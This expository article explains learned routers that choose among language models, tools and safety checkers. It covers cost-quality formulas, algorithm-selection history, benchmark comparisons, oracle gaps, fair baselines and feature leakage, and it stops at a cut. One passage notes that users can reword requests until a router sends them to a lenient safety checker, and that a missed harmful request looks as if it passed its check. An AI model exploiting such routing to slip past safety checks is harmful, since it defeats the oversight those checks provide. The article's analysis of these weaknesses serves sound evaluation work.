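# How learned routers among AI models, tools and safety checks fail

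## What a learned router is and where the idea comes from

A learned router is a small predictive model that decides which of several AI models, tools or checkers handles each request. The options it chooses from are called its pool. Operators of language models mostly want routers to save money, since an easy question rarely needs the most expensive model. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the fees of commercial models at the time differed by up to two orders of magnitude. A router can also choose the software tool that an AI agent calls or the safety check that examines a request, and a bad choice there can do more harm than wasting money. Computer scientists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s under the name algorithm selection, which means learning which algorithm to run on each instance of a problem.

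### The basic formula

Most routers come apart into a predictor and a selector. The predictor looks at a request and gives every pool member a score, usually an estimate of how good that member's answer would be. The selector takes the member with the highest score:

r(x) = argmaxᵢ q̂ᵢ(x)

Here x is the request, q̂ᵢ(x) is the estimated quality of member i's answer (the hat marks an estimate), and argmax means the member for which the quantity is largest. This rule ignores price. The version with a cost penalty is

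r(x) = argmaxᵢ [ q̂ᵢ(x) − λ ĉᵢ(x) ]

where ĉᵢ(x) is the estimated cost of running member i on the request, in money or in time, and λ is a number that fixes how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves that, for any cost budget, this rule is the best possible one for some value of λ, provided that a weighted coin toss settles ties. Its example has two models, with costs of 0.9 and 1. Their estimated quality is 0.8 and 0.5 on mathematics, 0.5 and 0.8 on code, and 0.8 and 0.9 on generic requests. At λ = 1, the first model gets the mathematics requests (−0.1 against −0.5) and the second gets the code requests (−0.2 against −0.4). Generic requests tie at −0.1, so a coin toss assigns them. When λ is above 3, the cheaper model gets every request, even code, where its estimated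 quality is much lower.

"Best possible" here means best according to the estimates. If q̂ᵢ is far from the true quality, the router maximises the wrong number, so Dekoninck and colleagues treat quality estimation as the critical part of the design. They found that cost is easier to approximate.

Recent systems use the same basic formula. *HM-ROUTER* (2026) scores each pair of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) by subtracting λ times the pair's average cost from its predicted chance of success. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) weights the two terms by 1 − λ and λ, so only accuracy counts when λ is 0 and only cost counts when λ is 1. With only two models in the pool, the formula reduces to a threshold rule that sends the request to the more expensive model when its predicted advantage in quality exceeds λ times its extra cost.

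### Oracle, best fixed model and oracle gap

Whether a router is worth having depends on how well the pool could do without it and how well it could do with a perfect router. An invented example with three models and five requests shows both, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C | Oracle | A router's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C: 1 |
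| Fix a Python bug | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A: 1 |
| Explain a clause in a lease | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B: 1 |
| Solve a geometry problem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A: 1 |
| Name a chemical compound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A: 0 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

The best fixed model is the model in the pool with the best average result when used for every request. Here it is A, which scores 0.6. The oracle is an imaginary router that has every model's result before it chooses. It scores 1.0, but nobody can deploy it. The oracle gap is the difference between these two scores, 0.4. The router in the last column scores 0.8, which closes half of the gap. Its choice made no difference on the first request, because all three models were right. It lost points only on the chemistry question, which only C could answer.

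Which option has the "best average result" depends on the data used to compare them. A is the baseline in the table because it has the best average on the test requests, which is known only in hindsight. An operator has to choose beforehand, using training data, and B might have done better there. The baseline would then be 0.4 and the oracle gap 0.6, and the same router would close two thirds of the gap. The oracle's score would not change, because it depends only on the requests and the pool.

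Researchers in algorithm selection call the best fixed model the "single best solver", the oracle the "virtual best solver", and the pool the "portfolio".

### From Rice's problem to SATzilla

The field's formulation comes from *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a Purdue University technical report that appeared in print in 1976. As *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012) describes it, the formulation has a space of problems, a space of algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem. The task is to find a mapping S(x) from problems to algorithms that yields high performance. Rice's refined model maps features, which are measurable properties of the problem, to algorithms, and nearly every practical system since has done the same. Rice called the choice of features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of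 algorithm selection.

Rice also listed weaker goals than finding the best algorithm for every problem. One is to find the mapping with the least loss within a restricted family. This fairly describes how routers are trained today. The designer chooses a family, such as linear models or a certain neural network, and training searches within it. The stronger goal is unattainable in general because, as Kotthoff reports, Guo showed in 2003 that the problem is undecidable.

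Choosing among algorithms is useful only when no single algorithm is best at everything. This is almost always the case for hard computational problems, and the standard example is propositional satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver tries to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Some solvers search a tree of partial assignments and do well on structured formulas from industry. Others, called local search solvers, start from a full assignment and improve it step by step. They do well on certain random formulas but cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

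*ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) shows how much choosing a solver for each instance could have helped in one track of the 2014 SAT Competition. The best single solver of 35, picked in hindsight, solved 77% of the 300 instances. An oracle that chose the best of the 35 for each instance would have solved 92%, about 45 more.

The case for selection is empirical. Solvers rely on heuristics that fail on particular kinds of instance, and different solvers often fail on different kinds. People often explain this pattern by the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, call this explanation incorrect. The theorem strictly requires arbitrary problems, but the problems people want to solve have compact descriptions, which most arbitrary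 problems lack. The theorem would be poor support for routing in any case because, as Kotthoff points out, it would also apply to the selector, which would lose on some problems whatever it gained on others.

Several decades passed before a system exploited this convincingly. SATzilla, a SAT solver built out of other SAT solvers, first competed in 2003, and its 2007 version won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in a competition with more than 30 entrants. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe how it worked. They collected 4,811 instances from earlier competitions, ran seven solvers on them, dropped the roughly one third that no solver finished within 1,200 seconds, and trained a regression model for each solver that predicts the logarithm of its runtime from 48 features of the formula. On a new instance, SATzilla then did the following:

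1. It ran one or two pre-solvers for a few seconds, before any analysis. In the category of random formulas a tree-search solver finished 47.8% of instances within five seconds, and a local search solver then finished 28.8% of the rest within two.
2. It computed the features, with a limit of 60 seconds.
3. If that computation crashed or ran out of time, it gave up on prediction and ran a backup solver, which the designers had chosen in advance as the one that did best on exactly such instances. Where such instances were too few, the best fixed solver filled the role.
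4. Otherwise it predicted every solver's runtime and ran the one with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashed, the next best took over.

Predicting runtimes has an advantage over training a classifier to pick the fastest solver. Many classifiers count every wrong choice as equally bad, even though a solver that is only slightly slower than the fastest is still a good choice. Runtime predictions distinguish slightly slower solvers from much slower ones.

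Feature computation timed out on 15.5% of the industrial test instances, so SATzilla used its backup solver on them and the learned part of the system made no decision. SATzilla also gained least on industrial formulas, where its average runtime was 23% better than that of its best component solver. On random formulas it was more than three times as fast. On the mixture of all categories it averaged 159 seconds, against 389 for March_dl04, the component with the best average over the whole collection. These times include the pre-solvers and the feature computation, as they should in any comparison of routers.

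### ASlib and the two competitions

Solver authors resented losing to SATzilla, which succeeded by combining their own programs, and from 2013 the SAT competitions excluded entries that explicitly combined more than two solvers. The competitions had also been poorly suited to testing selectors, because their benchmarks changed every year and favoured instances that were hard for existing solvers. Bischl and colleagues built ASlib, a public benchmark library, to replace them for this purpose. Each ASlib scenario records the result of every algorithm on every instance, along with the instance's features and the time it took to compute them. Researchers can therefore test a new selector by looking up results instead of running solvers, and two researchers who test the same selector get the same answer.

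The library made possible two open competitions, described in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018). Each entrant's score was the share of the oracle gap that remained. A score of 0 meant matching the oracle, 1 meant doing no better than the best fixed solver chosen on the training instances, and more than 1 meant doing worse than that solver. The 2015 winner averaged 0.37 over 13 scenarios and the 2017 winner 0.38 over 11, so each closed a little over 60% of the gap. The two weakest entries in 2017 scored 2.10 and 2.51, which is much worse than using the best fixed solver every time.

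The averages hide a very wide spread.

| Scenario | Pool | Median entrant's remaining gap | Best entrant's remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT11-RAND | 9 solvers, random formulas | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| SAT12-ALL (2017) | 31 solvers, mixed formulas | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| SAT11-INDU | 18 solvers, industrial formulas | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| OPENML-WEKA-2017 | 30 machine-learning algorithms | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| CSP-Minizinc-Obj-2016 | 8 constraint solvers, scored on solution quality | 1.59 | 0.02 |

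Lindauer and colleagues were suspicious of the overall winner's strong score in the last row, so they reran that system with 1,500 different random seeds. It matched or beat its official score in fewer than one run in 200. With its median score on this one scenario, it would have dropped from first place overall to third. They also tried a plain selector of their own on 100 random splits of the machine-learning scenario. It did worse than the best fixed algorithm on 18 of them, so the choice of split alone could turn a gain into a loss.

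The oracle was a faulty benchmark on one set of random formulas. Most entrants failed to beat the best fixed solver there, probably because the solvers are randomised and had run only once per instance. An oracle that picks the luckiest run looks better than any selector could be. Language models usually sample their answers at random too, so an oracle built from one answer per model can be inflated in the same way.

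In the wider literature on combinatorial problems, Kerschke and colleagues report that state-of-the-art selectors close between 25% and 96% of the gap. The field's results support the claim that selection can work very well, but they give almost no basis for predicting how well a selector will work on a pool and a set of problems that nobody has measured.

### Kinds of language-model router

Routers for language models differ mainly in what they know when they decide. (Expert gating inside a mixture-of-experts model, where part of a single network sends pieces of text to sub-networks trained along with it, is a different mechanism.)

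The most common design is a classifier that reads the request and chooses a model before any has answered. RouteLLM (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example. It estimates the probability that a strong, expensive model would beat a weak, cheap one on the request, and picks the strong model when that probability reaches a threshold α. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) equates α with the cutoff set by a cost penalty, which makes RouteLLM the two-model case of the general formula.

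The training data were 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. On average, each pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the votes, so Ong and colleagues grouped the models into tiers and trained the router on tiers instead of individual models. They tried four predictors of increasing size, from a similarity-weighted ranking that needs no training to a language model with eight billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one, they reported cutting costs by more than half with little loss of quality. In one of their examples, the router recovers half of the quality difference between the two models by sending about 37% of requests to GPT-4, whereas random routing would have to send 50%.

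Nearest-neighbour routers use a store of past requests, with each model's results, instead of a classifier. They find the stored requests most similar to the new one and pick the model that did best on those. *RerouteGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on routers, treats such similarity-based designs as a separate class from classifiers and scoring models. A related design sorts requests into clusters and assigns a model to each cluster. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, note that clustering makes it practical to add a new model, because the operator measures it on the existing clusters and retrains nothing. The weakness of nearest-neighbour routing is that it relies on the closest stored requests even when they are nothing like the new one.

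A cascade gets an answer from one model before deciding whether to try another. FrugalGPT, also from 2023, learns a fixed order in which to try models. As Moslem and Kelleher describe it, a small language model uses the request and the answer to score the answer's reliability. If the score clears the threshold for that step, the user gets the answer; otherwise, the request goes to the next model. Chen and colleagues reported that this could match the best single model of the day, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost.

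A cascade has better evidence than a classifier because it can inspect real output, but every model it tries adds to the cost. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, the first model returns a long answer with 30% confidence. Running a second model would raise expected quality from 0.3 to 0.6 and total cost from 1 to 3. If λ, the weight given to cost, is 0.1, the cascade runs the second model. If λ is 1, the added cost outweighs the expected gain in quality, so the cascade stops and returns the first answer despite the low confidence.

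Agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, often route by making a tool call. xRouter, one system in the survey by Moslem and Kelleher, is a language model that can either answer a request itself or call other models as tools. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as cost rises. Such a router may choose several times in one task, and each choice changes the input to the next.

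The pool can also consist of checkers, such as programs that verify an answer or safety classifiers, which judge whether a request or answer is harmful. The formula stays the same, but q̂ᵢ now stands for the chance that checker i catches a problem. Cascades are used here too, with a classifier that uses less compute running before a stronger one. Mistakes can be harder to notice than when routing among models. A user who gets a poor answer from a weak model may complain, but if a harmful request goes to a checker that misses it, the log shows that the request passed its check.

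### What carries over from algorithm selection

Much of the older field applies directly to learned routers, including the formula, the use of the oracle gap to measure how much routing could improve results, and the practice of counting the router's own overhead when evaluating it. The backup solver also carries over, as a reminder that a router needs a carefully chosen fallback for requests it cannot process.

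Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), whose own backgrounds are partly in algorithm selection, call the analogy "useful but incomplete" in *Routeability Before Routing*. One difference is that SAT solvers' runtimes vary by fine degrees, while many language-model benchmarks mark answers only right or wrong, so models often tie. With a pool of 66 models, they found that on three of four benchmarks more than half the pool shared the top score on the median request. On three of the four, their simple routers did worse than the best single model chosen on training data.

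The inputs also differ. SATzilla used quantities that experts had picked because they bear on how hard a formula is, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. A language-model router gets free text and usually turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures what the text is about. Two requests on the same subject can have nearly the same embedding but differ greatly in difficulty.

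People who wrote SAT benchmarks wanted to defeat solvers and had no reason to care which solver a selector picked, but users of a language model sometimes do care which model or checker they get. Someone who wants the expensive model at the cheap model's price, or a lenient checker instead of a strict one, can reword a request until the router selects it, since the router bases its choice only on the text that person writes.

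Finally, a SAT solver is a fixed program, so ASlib's stored results stay valid. But a company that hosts a language model can replace it at any time without changing its name, and the router then keeps using estimates made for the old model.

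## Choosing a fair baseline and measuring the gain

A router takes work to build and adds a component that can fail, so it should beat the obvious alternative of sending every request to the single best model. Comparing it with a weaker baseline can make a bad router look good. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods, five of them on a pool of 20 small language models and 15 datasets. One router, RouterDC, averaged 61.3% correct, well above the 48.8% from picking models at random. But Qwen3-8B, the best model in the pool, averaged 68.0% by itself, so an operator would have lost almost seven percentage points by using RouterDC instead.

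### How hindsight distorts the comparison

The choice of best fixed model depends on the data used to make it, as the earlier three-model example showed. The choice of router settings does too, and using the test requests for either choice biases the comparison. In the invented example below, an operator has two models and a router with three possible thresholds. The validation requests are training data that the operator held out when fitting the router.

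| Option | Correct out of 100 validation requests | Correct out of 100 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 68 |
| Model B | 69 | 73 |
| Router, threshold 0.3 | 74 | 70 |
| Router, threshold 0.5 | 73 | 71 |
| Router, threshold 0.7 | 71 | 76 |

Using only the validation column, the operator would pick model A and the 0.3 threshold. On the test requests, model A scores 68 and the router with that threshold scores 70, a gain of 2. If an evaluator instead uses the model that did best on the test as the baseline, which is B with 73, the same router loses by 3. If the evaluator keeps A as the baseline but uses the threshold that did best on the test, the router gains 8. If the evaluator uses the test results to choose both, the gain is 3, which happens to be close to the gain of 2 from using validation alone.

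Both errors have the same cause. A test score reflects true accuracy plus some luck in which questions came up, and the highest of several scores has usually had good luck. In symbols,

E[maxₘ p̂ₘ] ≥ maxₘ pₘ

where pₘ is model m's true accuracy, p̂ₘ is its score on the test, and E is the average over all the tests one might have drawn. The bias grows with the number of options and is worst when they are nearly equal. A developer who tries forty router settings against three models will therefore tend to favour the router, even if both choices use the test data.

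The right baseline for a deployment decision is the model chosen on training data. The model that turns out to be best on the test data is a harder baseline to beat. A router that beats it has done well, but one that narrowly fails may still be worth using. The two baselines can perform very differently when test requests differ in kind from training requests, as they do in some safety data.

### What the pool offers and what a router can reach

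Even with a fair baseline, a small gain has several possible explanations. The pool may have little to offer, the request may not reveal which model to use, or the training may have failed. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, define a quantity for each. Let p* be the true accuracy of the best fixed model and q the probability that at least one model in the pool answers a request correctly. The oracle's gain is

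G_out = q − p*

which is the oracle gap for the whole population of requests instead of a sample. Next, let Z be whatever the router can see before any model answers, such as the request's text or a task label. The best conceivable rule looks at Z and picks the model most likely to be right. Its gain is

G_Z = E[maxₘ P(model m is right | Z)] − p*

Finally, G_learn is the gain of an actual trained router on new test requests, over a baseline fixed in advance.

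Shihab and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ G_Z ≤ G_out

The left side holds because one possible rule is to ignore Z and always use the best fixed model. The right side holds because the oracle chooses based on which answers are right, while the rule uses only the chance that each answer is right. No trained router can beat the best rule for the same Z, so G_learn is at most G_Z when the baseline is the true best fixed model. G_learn can also be negative.

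Suppose half of all requests concern programming and half concern law. Model A is right on 80% of the programming requests and 40% of the legal ones, model B is the reverse, and their errors are independent. Either model alone scores 60%. Choosing the better model for each subject scores 80%, so G_Z is 20 points. At least one model is right on 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 88% of requests, so G_out is 28 points. A router that identifies the subject correctly 75% of the time scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%, a gain of 10 points. Better training could add another 10 points, but the remaining 8 would require some input besides the subject.

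A router can gain nothing even when G_Z is not zero. The best rule may lie outside the family of rules that the designer searched, or the training may have stopped at a poor solution. The training labels may also be arbitrary, as when several models answer a question correctly and the designer marks only one of them as the right choice. Proving that the signal is absent requires an upper bound on G_Z. Shihab and colleagues can calculate one when Z takes only a few values, such as task labels or bands of prompt length, by measuring every model on the prompts that share each value. That bound covers only the signal in those values, and the full text of the prompt may hold more.

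### How much routers recovered on four benchmarks

To measure these quantities, Shihab and colleagues ran eight open models from six families, with roughly 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. They trained the routers on four fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest, rotating the split until every question had been used for testing.

They also corrected a common statistical mistake. Evaluators often pick the best model on the test questions, then compute a confidence interval for the oracle's lead as if they had chosen that model in advance. Such an interval can miss the true gap more often than the stated 5% of the time. The corrected method computes intervals for the oracle and every model, wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% probability. The lower limit for the gap is then the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the models. On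 ARC-Challenge, this widens the interval from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1. Evaluators who choose the baseline on separate data can use an ordinary exact interval.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best fixed model | Oracle | Gap in points (corrected interval) | Best router's gain in points | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 (1.6–18.1) | 1.4 | 14.4% |
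| HellaSwag (common sense) | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 (16.2–39.3) | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 (4.1–35.6) | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 (18.1–42.6) | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The measured gaps run from 9.7 to 30.7 points. Every interval lies above zero, so the gaps exist, but their size is much less certain. The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, a lead of only three to eight questions per benchmark. Shihab and colleagues also calculated an interval for the gain of the best among eleven options, the eight fixed models and three routers. On all four benchmarks its lower limit was zero, and its upper limits ranged from 12 to 21 points. We therefore can't conclude that any of these routers beats the best fixed model, though one could still be valuable.

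The baseline here was the best model for each benchmark separately, so routers got no credit for telling science from arithmetic, which is probably the easiest part of the job. Guessing may also have inflated the oracle's score. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice with four options, and if eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90% of questions. No small router could be expected to predict which model would guess correctly. (In principle the full text is enough to predict this, because these models answered deterministically and a rule that simulated all eight could match the oracle. G_Z is therefore a very loose bound when Z is the full text, and more useful when Z is coarse.) Guessing cannot explain the whole gap between the oracle and the baseline, because arithmetic answers are hard to guess and the gap on GSM8K is still 20 points.

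### Luck in the oracle's score

Random sampling of answers can also inflate the oracle, as randomised solvers probably did in the algorithm selection competitions. In *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, Chen (2026) attributes 12% to 36% of the reported gap between router and oracle, on real pools of open models, to noise from recording only one answer per model. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) examined a more extreme case, five versions of one vision-language model trained from different random seeds. They estimated an oracle gap of 0.113, and sampling noise alone reproduced 0.096 of it. In a control pool whose models specialised predictably, a router recovered about half the gap.

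*VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for choosing among video-generation settings, picked the best option for each prompt on one random seed and scored that choice on another. A gap of 0.426 on the first seed shrank to 0.199 on the second, 47% of its original size. The study also retrained the router on shuffled labels, which removes any real link between prompts and results. The router gained 0.188 with the true labels and 0.010 with the shuffled ones, so nearly all of its gain came from real information about the prompts. The same procedure found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models from another benchmark.

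Using repeated answers does not always shrink the oracle's lead over the best router by much. In *The Routing Plateau*, taking the majority result of ten answers per model lowered the oracle's score on one benchmark from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of that lead.

### The routing plateau

That study compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same data split for all of them. The top five methods' average scores across the benchmarks were within 0.22 points of one another. Even the best configuration on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Plain nearest-neighbour routing came second overall.

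The proposed explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and little about which model will succeed on a particular request. This raises costs when the strongest model is also the most expensive.

One test used hard requests, which only a few models in the pool answered correctly. A router that could distinguish between requests should choose differently on these. The routers tested chose models in almost the same proportions as on all requests, heavily favouring the model with the best average, even though the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the pool. Hard requests made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the distance to the oracle. That is partly true by definition, since any choice is more likely to be wrong when few models are right, so the almost unchanged proportions are better evidence that the routers were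 not distinguishing between requests.

Pairs of leading routers chose different models on as many as 70% of requests, yet the median difference in accuracy on each benchmark was about half a point or less. Each router did better than the other on some requests and worse on nearly as many. The researchers also measured how often a router ranked a model that answered correctly above one that did not. Across the benchmarks, no learned router using a fixed text encoder (the model that turns requests into embeddings) beat nearest-neighbour routing by more than 0.6 points on this measure.

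More data helped a little. The researchers expanded one benchmark's training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371 and retrained eight routers.

| Change | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| More than ten times the data | 0.47 |
| More data, and training the encoder along with the router | 1.19 |
| Both, with a larger encoder | 1.24 |

After all three changes, the routers averaged 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing reached the same 69.4% with the extra data and the larger encoder, but without training the encoder.

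Given these results, another design of the same type is unlikely to close the gap. The request may still contain signal that all 21 methods miss because they share a weakness. The researchers suggest giving routers evidence beyond the request, such as the beginning of a model's answer.

### How much of the gain comes from task type

If routers learn only coarse patterns, a simple table that assigns one model to each dataset might do as well. Li and colleagues calculated how well such a table could score by choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight. On their pool of small models, it scored 73.1%, against 68.0% for the best fixed model, also chosen in hindsight. The best router, which only sorts requests into clusters, scored 71.9%, gaining 3.9 of the 5.1 points available from knowing the dataset. The full oracle scored 91.6%, and the router closed only 17% of the gap between the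 best fixed model and the oracle. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, the router picked a correct model 24.6% of the time, compared with 15% or less for a random pick.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 294 questions, which covered seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, but 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) still changed between right and wrong. Lee counted an answer as correct only if it was correct both times. By that rule, Claude Opus 5, the best fixed model in hindsight, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, so routing could gain at most 29. A fixed table with one model per task type recovers 21 of them. Choosing separately for each language within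 a task type recovers two more, leaving six.

Lee's table estimates G_Z with task type as Z, but the estimate is probably too high. Lee chose the entries on the same 294 questions used to score them, with no separate test set. Each entry is the best of 14 models on 42 questions. The table recovers 21 questions, an average of three per task type, while rerunning a model changes about two of its 42 scores. Requiring two correct answers removes some of this variation between runs, but not the variation from which questions were sampled. Each task type also came from a single source, and the table is given the task type, which a deployed system might have to infer.

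The choice of best fixed model was unstable. Five different models came first across ten scoring rules, three of which covered only one language each. Claude Opus 5 led by one question under the main rule, but its score changed from 249 to 252 between the two runs.

Before scoring the answers, Lee decided to consider a learned router only if the oracle led by at least five points. The oracle led by 9.9, but Lee adopted a table anyway because so few questions remained for a router to improve. The adopted version gives up some accuracy to save money, but it still got 262 questions right at $3.33 per run, while Claude Opus 5 got 245 right at $7.69. Where task types are known in advance, such a table is worth trying before a router because it is easy to build and anyone can read it. It still needs a test on new questions.

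Some results are more favourable to learned routers. *LLMRouter* (2026) reports a 14.6% improvement over the strongest fixed model on a benchmark that mixes text, images, video, time series and requests tailored to individual users. The improvement is relative, so a baseline score of 50% would rise by 7.3 percentage points. Routers seem best at using large differences between kinds of task, which such a varied benchmark probably offers. Under tighter cost limits, the ranking of the routers reversed and simpler designs performed better than complex ones.

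### A commercial router against fixed models

Li and colleagues also tested routers that trade accuracy against price, using 13 leading models of late 2025 and ten datasets. GPT-5 was the best single model in hindsight, with 66.0% accuracy. The best router, Avengers-Pro, either raised this to 68.6% or matched GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. The 31.7% saving is an optimistic estimate because it comes from the cheapest setting, out of 101, that matched GPT-5 on the test questions. An operator would have had to choose a setting beforehand, and a slightly cheaper one would have been less accurate than GPT-5.

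The only commercial product in the comparison was the automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models. It averaged 49.7%, which is 24.7% lower than GPT-5's average in relative terms. The router had no score on one dataset, but excluding it for both changes the gap only to 24.2%. OpenRouter chooses which models its router can use, so the comparison did not test routing methods on equal terms. But those models included GPT-5, which a customer could have called directly.

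The automatic router cost about 23% less than GPT-5 on the nine datasets that both completed, but that saving does not make up for the result. Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper fixed model, averaged 57.6% on those datasets at under 4% of the router's cost. It was not in OpenRouter's pool but was available to anyone choosing a model. A router meant to save money therefore has to beat cheap fixed models as well as the most accurate one.

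### Why a larger pool can hurt

Adding a model to the pool can never lower the oracle's score, but it can lower the router's. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, analysed what happens when a designer uses training data to choose both the pool and the selector. The difference between average performance in training and expected performance on new problems is bounded by a quantity that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

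√((d + κ) / N)

where κ is the size of the pool, N is the number of training problems, and d measures how flexible the selector is. A pool four times as large can therefore need about four times as much data for the same guarantee. Often d grows as well. For a selector that makes one linear prediction per pool member, it grows roughly with the number of features times the number of members.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that overfitting this severe can occur even with an extremely simple selector. Their construction divides problems into κ groups and lets the selector identify the group perfectly, but the designer still has to choose an algorithm setting for each group. By placing each setting just above or just below a cutoff, the designer can reproduce any pattern of success and failure on κ training problems, including one due purely to chance.

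They then trained selectors to choose the value of one parameter in CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, from a pool of values. With 200,000 training problems, test performance kept improving as the pool grew to ten, although the gap between training and test performance widened. With 100 or 1,000 training problems, test performance began to worsen once the pool passed a certain size.

For language models, Li and colleagues found that most of the oracle's improvement comes from the first few models added, and that a small pool of the most accurate models can beat a larger random one. Shihab and colleagues tried choosing models whose answers complement each other, but found that the better coverage did not produce a better router. An operator should therefore add a model only if it improves the trained router's performance on validation data, regardless of its effect on the oracle's.

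### The comparison to ask for

An evaluator should ask for the results in every row below, all measured on the same test requests. Each row should give accuracy, total cost (including the router's own), and a confidence interval for the difference from the proposed router. The developer should fix every choice before seeing any test results, except in the rows marked as hindsight.

| Row | How to choose it | What the comparison tests |
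|---|---|---|
| Proposed router | Settings fixed on validation data | |
| Best fixed model | Training data | Whether the router beats what the operator would otherwise use |
| Best fixed model | Hindsight, on the test data | Whether the gain survives a harsher baseline |
| Fixed model, or random mix of two, at the router's cost | Training data | Whether the router spends money better than a coin toss would |
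| One model per task type | Training data | Whether the router has learned more than task type |
| Nearest-neighbour router | Training data | Whether a more complex design adds anything |
| Proposed router trained on shuffled labels | Same settings as the proposed router | Whether the gain depends on real information about requests |
| Proposed router, run again | No changes | How much the score moves without any change |
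| Oracle | Hindsight on one run, scored on another | How much of the oracle gap is repeatable |

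## Choosing features and keeping answers from leaking into them

A router can beat a fair baseline in testing and still fail in use because it scored well using features that won't help it there. Three faults can make worthless features look good: related items in both the training and test sets, shortcuts, and information that exists only after a model has answered.

### Three faults and how they arise

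Related items in the training and test sets let a router look up a result instead of predicting it. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, removed about 3,000 duplicates and near-duplicates from EmbedLLM, a collection of results from 112 models on 36,054 questions. Some differed only in the order of the answer options. A nearest-neighbour router that had stored one copy would find it when tested on the other. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, used embeddings to find and remove such questions from their benchmark. Removing copies still leaves questions from the same exam in both the training and test sets.

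A shortcut is a cue that predicts the best choice in the training data but does not affect how the models perform. Benchmarks contain many of these cues. Every EmbedLLM question taken from MMLU, the test of 57 academic subjects, opens with the same sentence about multiple-choice questions and ends with "Answer:". Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Routing Without Embeddings* that a router can learn to recognise this wrapper and pick whichever model did best on MMLU. Real users do not wrap their requests this way. The researchers removed the wrappers before training any router. They also put every EmbedLLM question on a single line, because some sources gave each answer option its own line and others used one paragraph, so layout alone could identify the source.

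Information that is available only after a model answers usually gets into a router's features by accident. Benchmark files often store each answer's length, price and score in the same row as the question. Suppose model A writes long answers mainly when it is struggling. A router that receives the length of A's answer will look very good in testing at predicting when to use model B instead. Once deployed, it has to choose before A has written anything. The operator could run A first, but that turns the router into a cascade, and the comparison should then include the cost of A's answer.

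A developer can catch this third fault by writing down when each input becomes available.

| Input | When a router could have it | Whether to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | Before any model runs | Yes, without benchmark wrappers |
| Task type | Before any model runs, if the application supplies it | Yes, if live requests carry it too |
| Name of the source dataset | Only in a benchmark | No |
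| Internal activity of a small model reading the request | Before any answer | Yes, counting the cost of the reading |
| Beginning of a model's answer, as *The Routing Plateau* suggests | Once that model has started | Yes, counting the cost of starting it |
| Length, price or delay of an answer | After the answer | Only as a prediction |
| Share of models that answered correctly | After every model has answered and someone has marked the answers | Only as something to predict |

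### How useless features passed a test

The other two faults are harder to catch, because the features are available on time and the test score looks sound. In *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, Petelin and Cenikj (2025) built features that should not work, to show how misleading a score can be.

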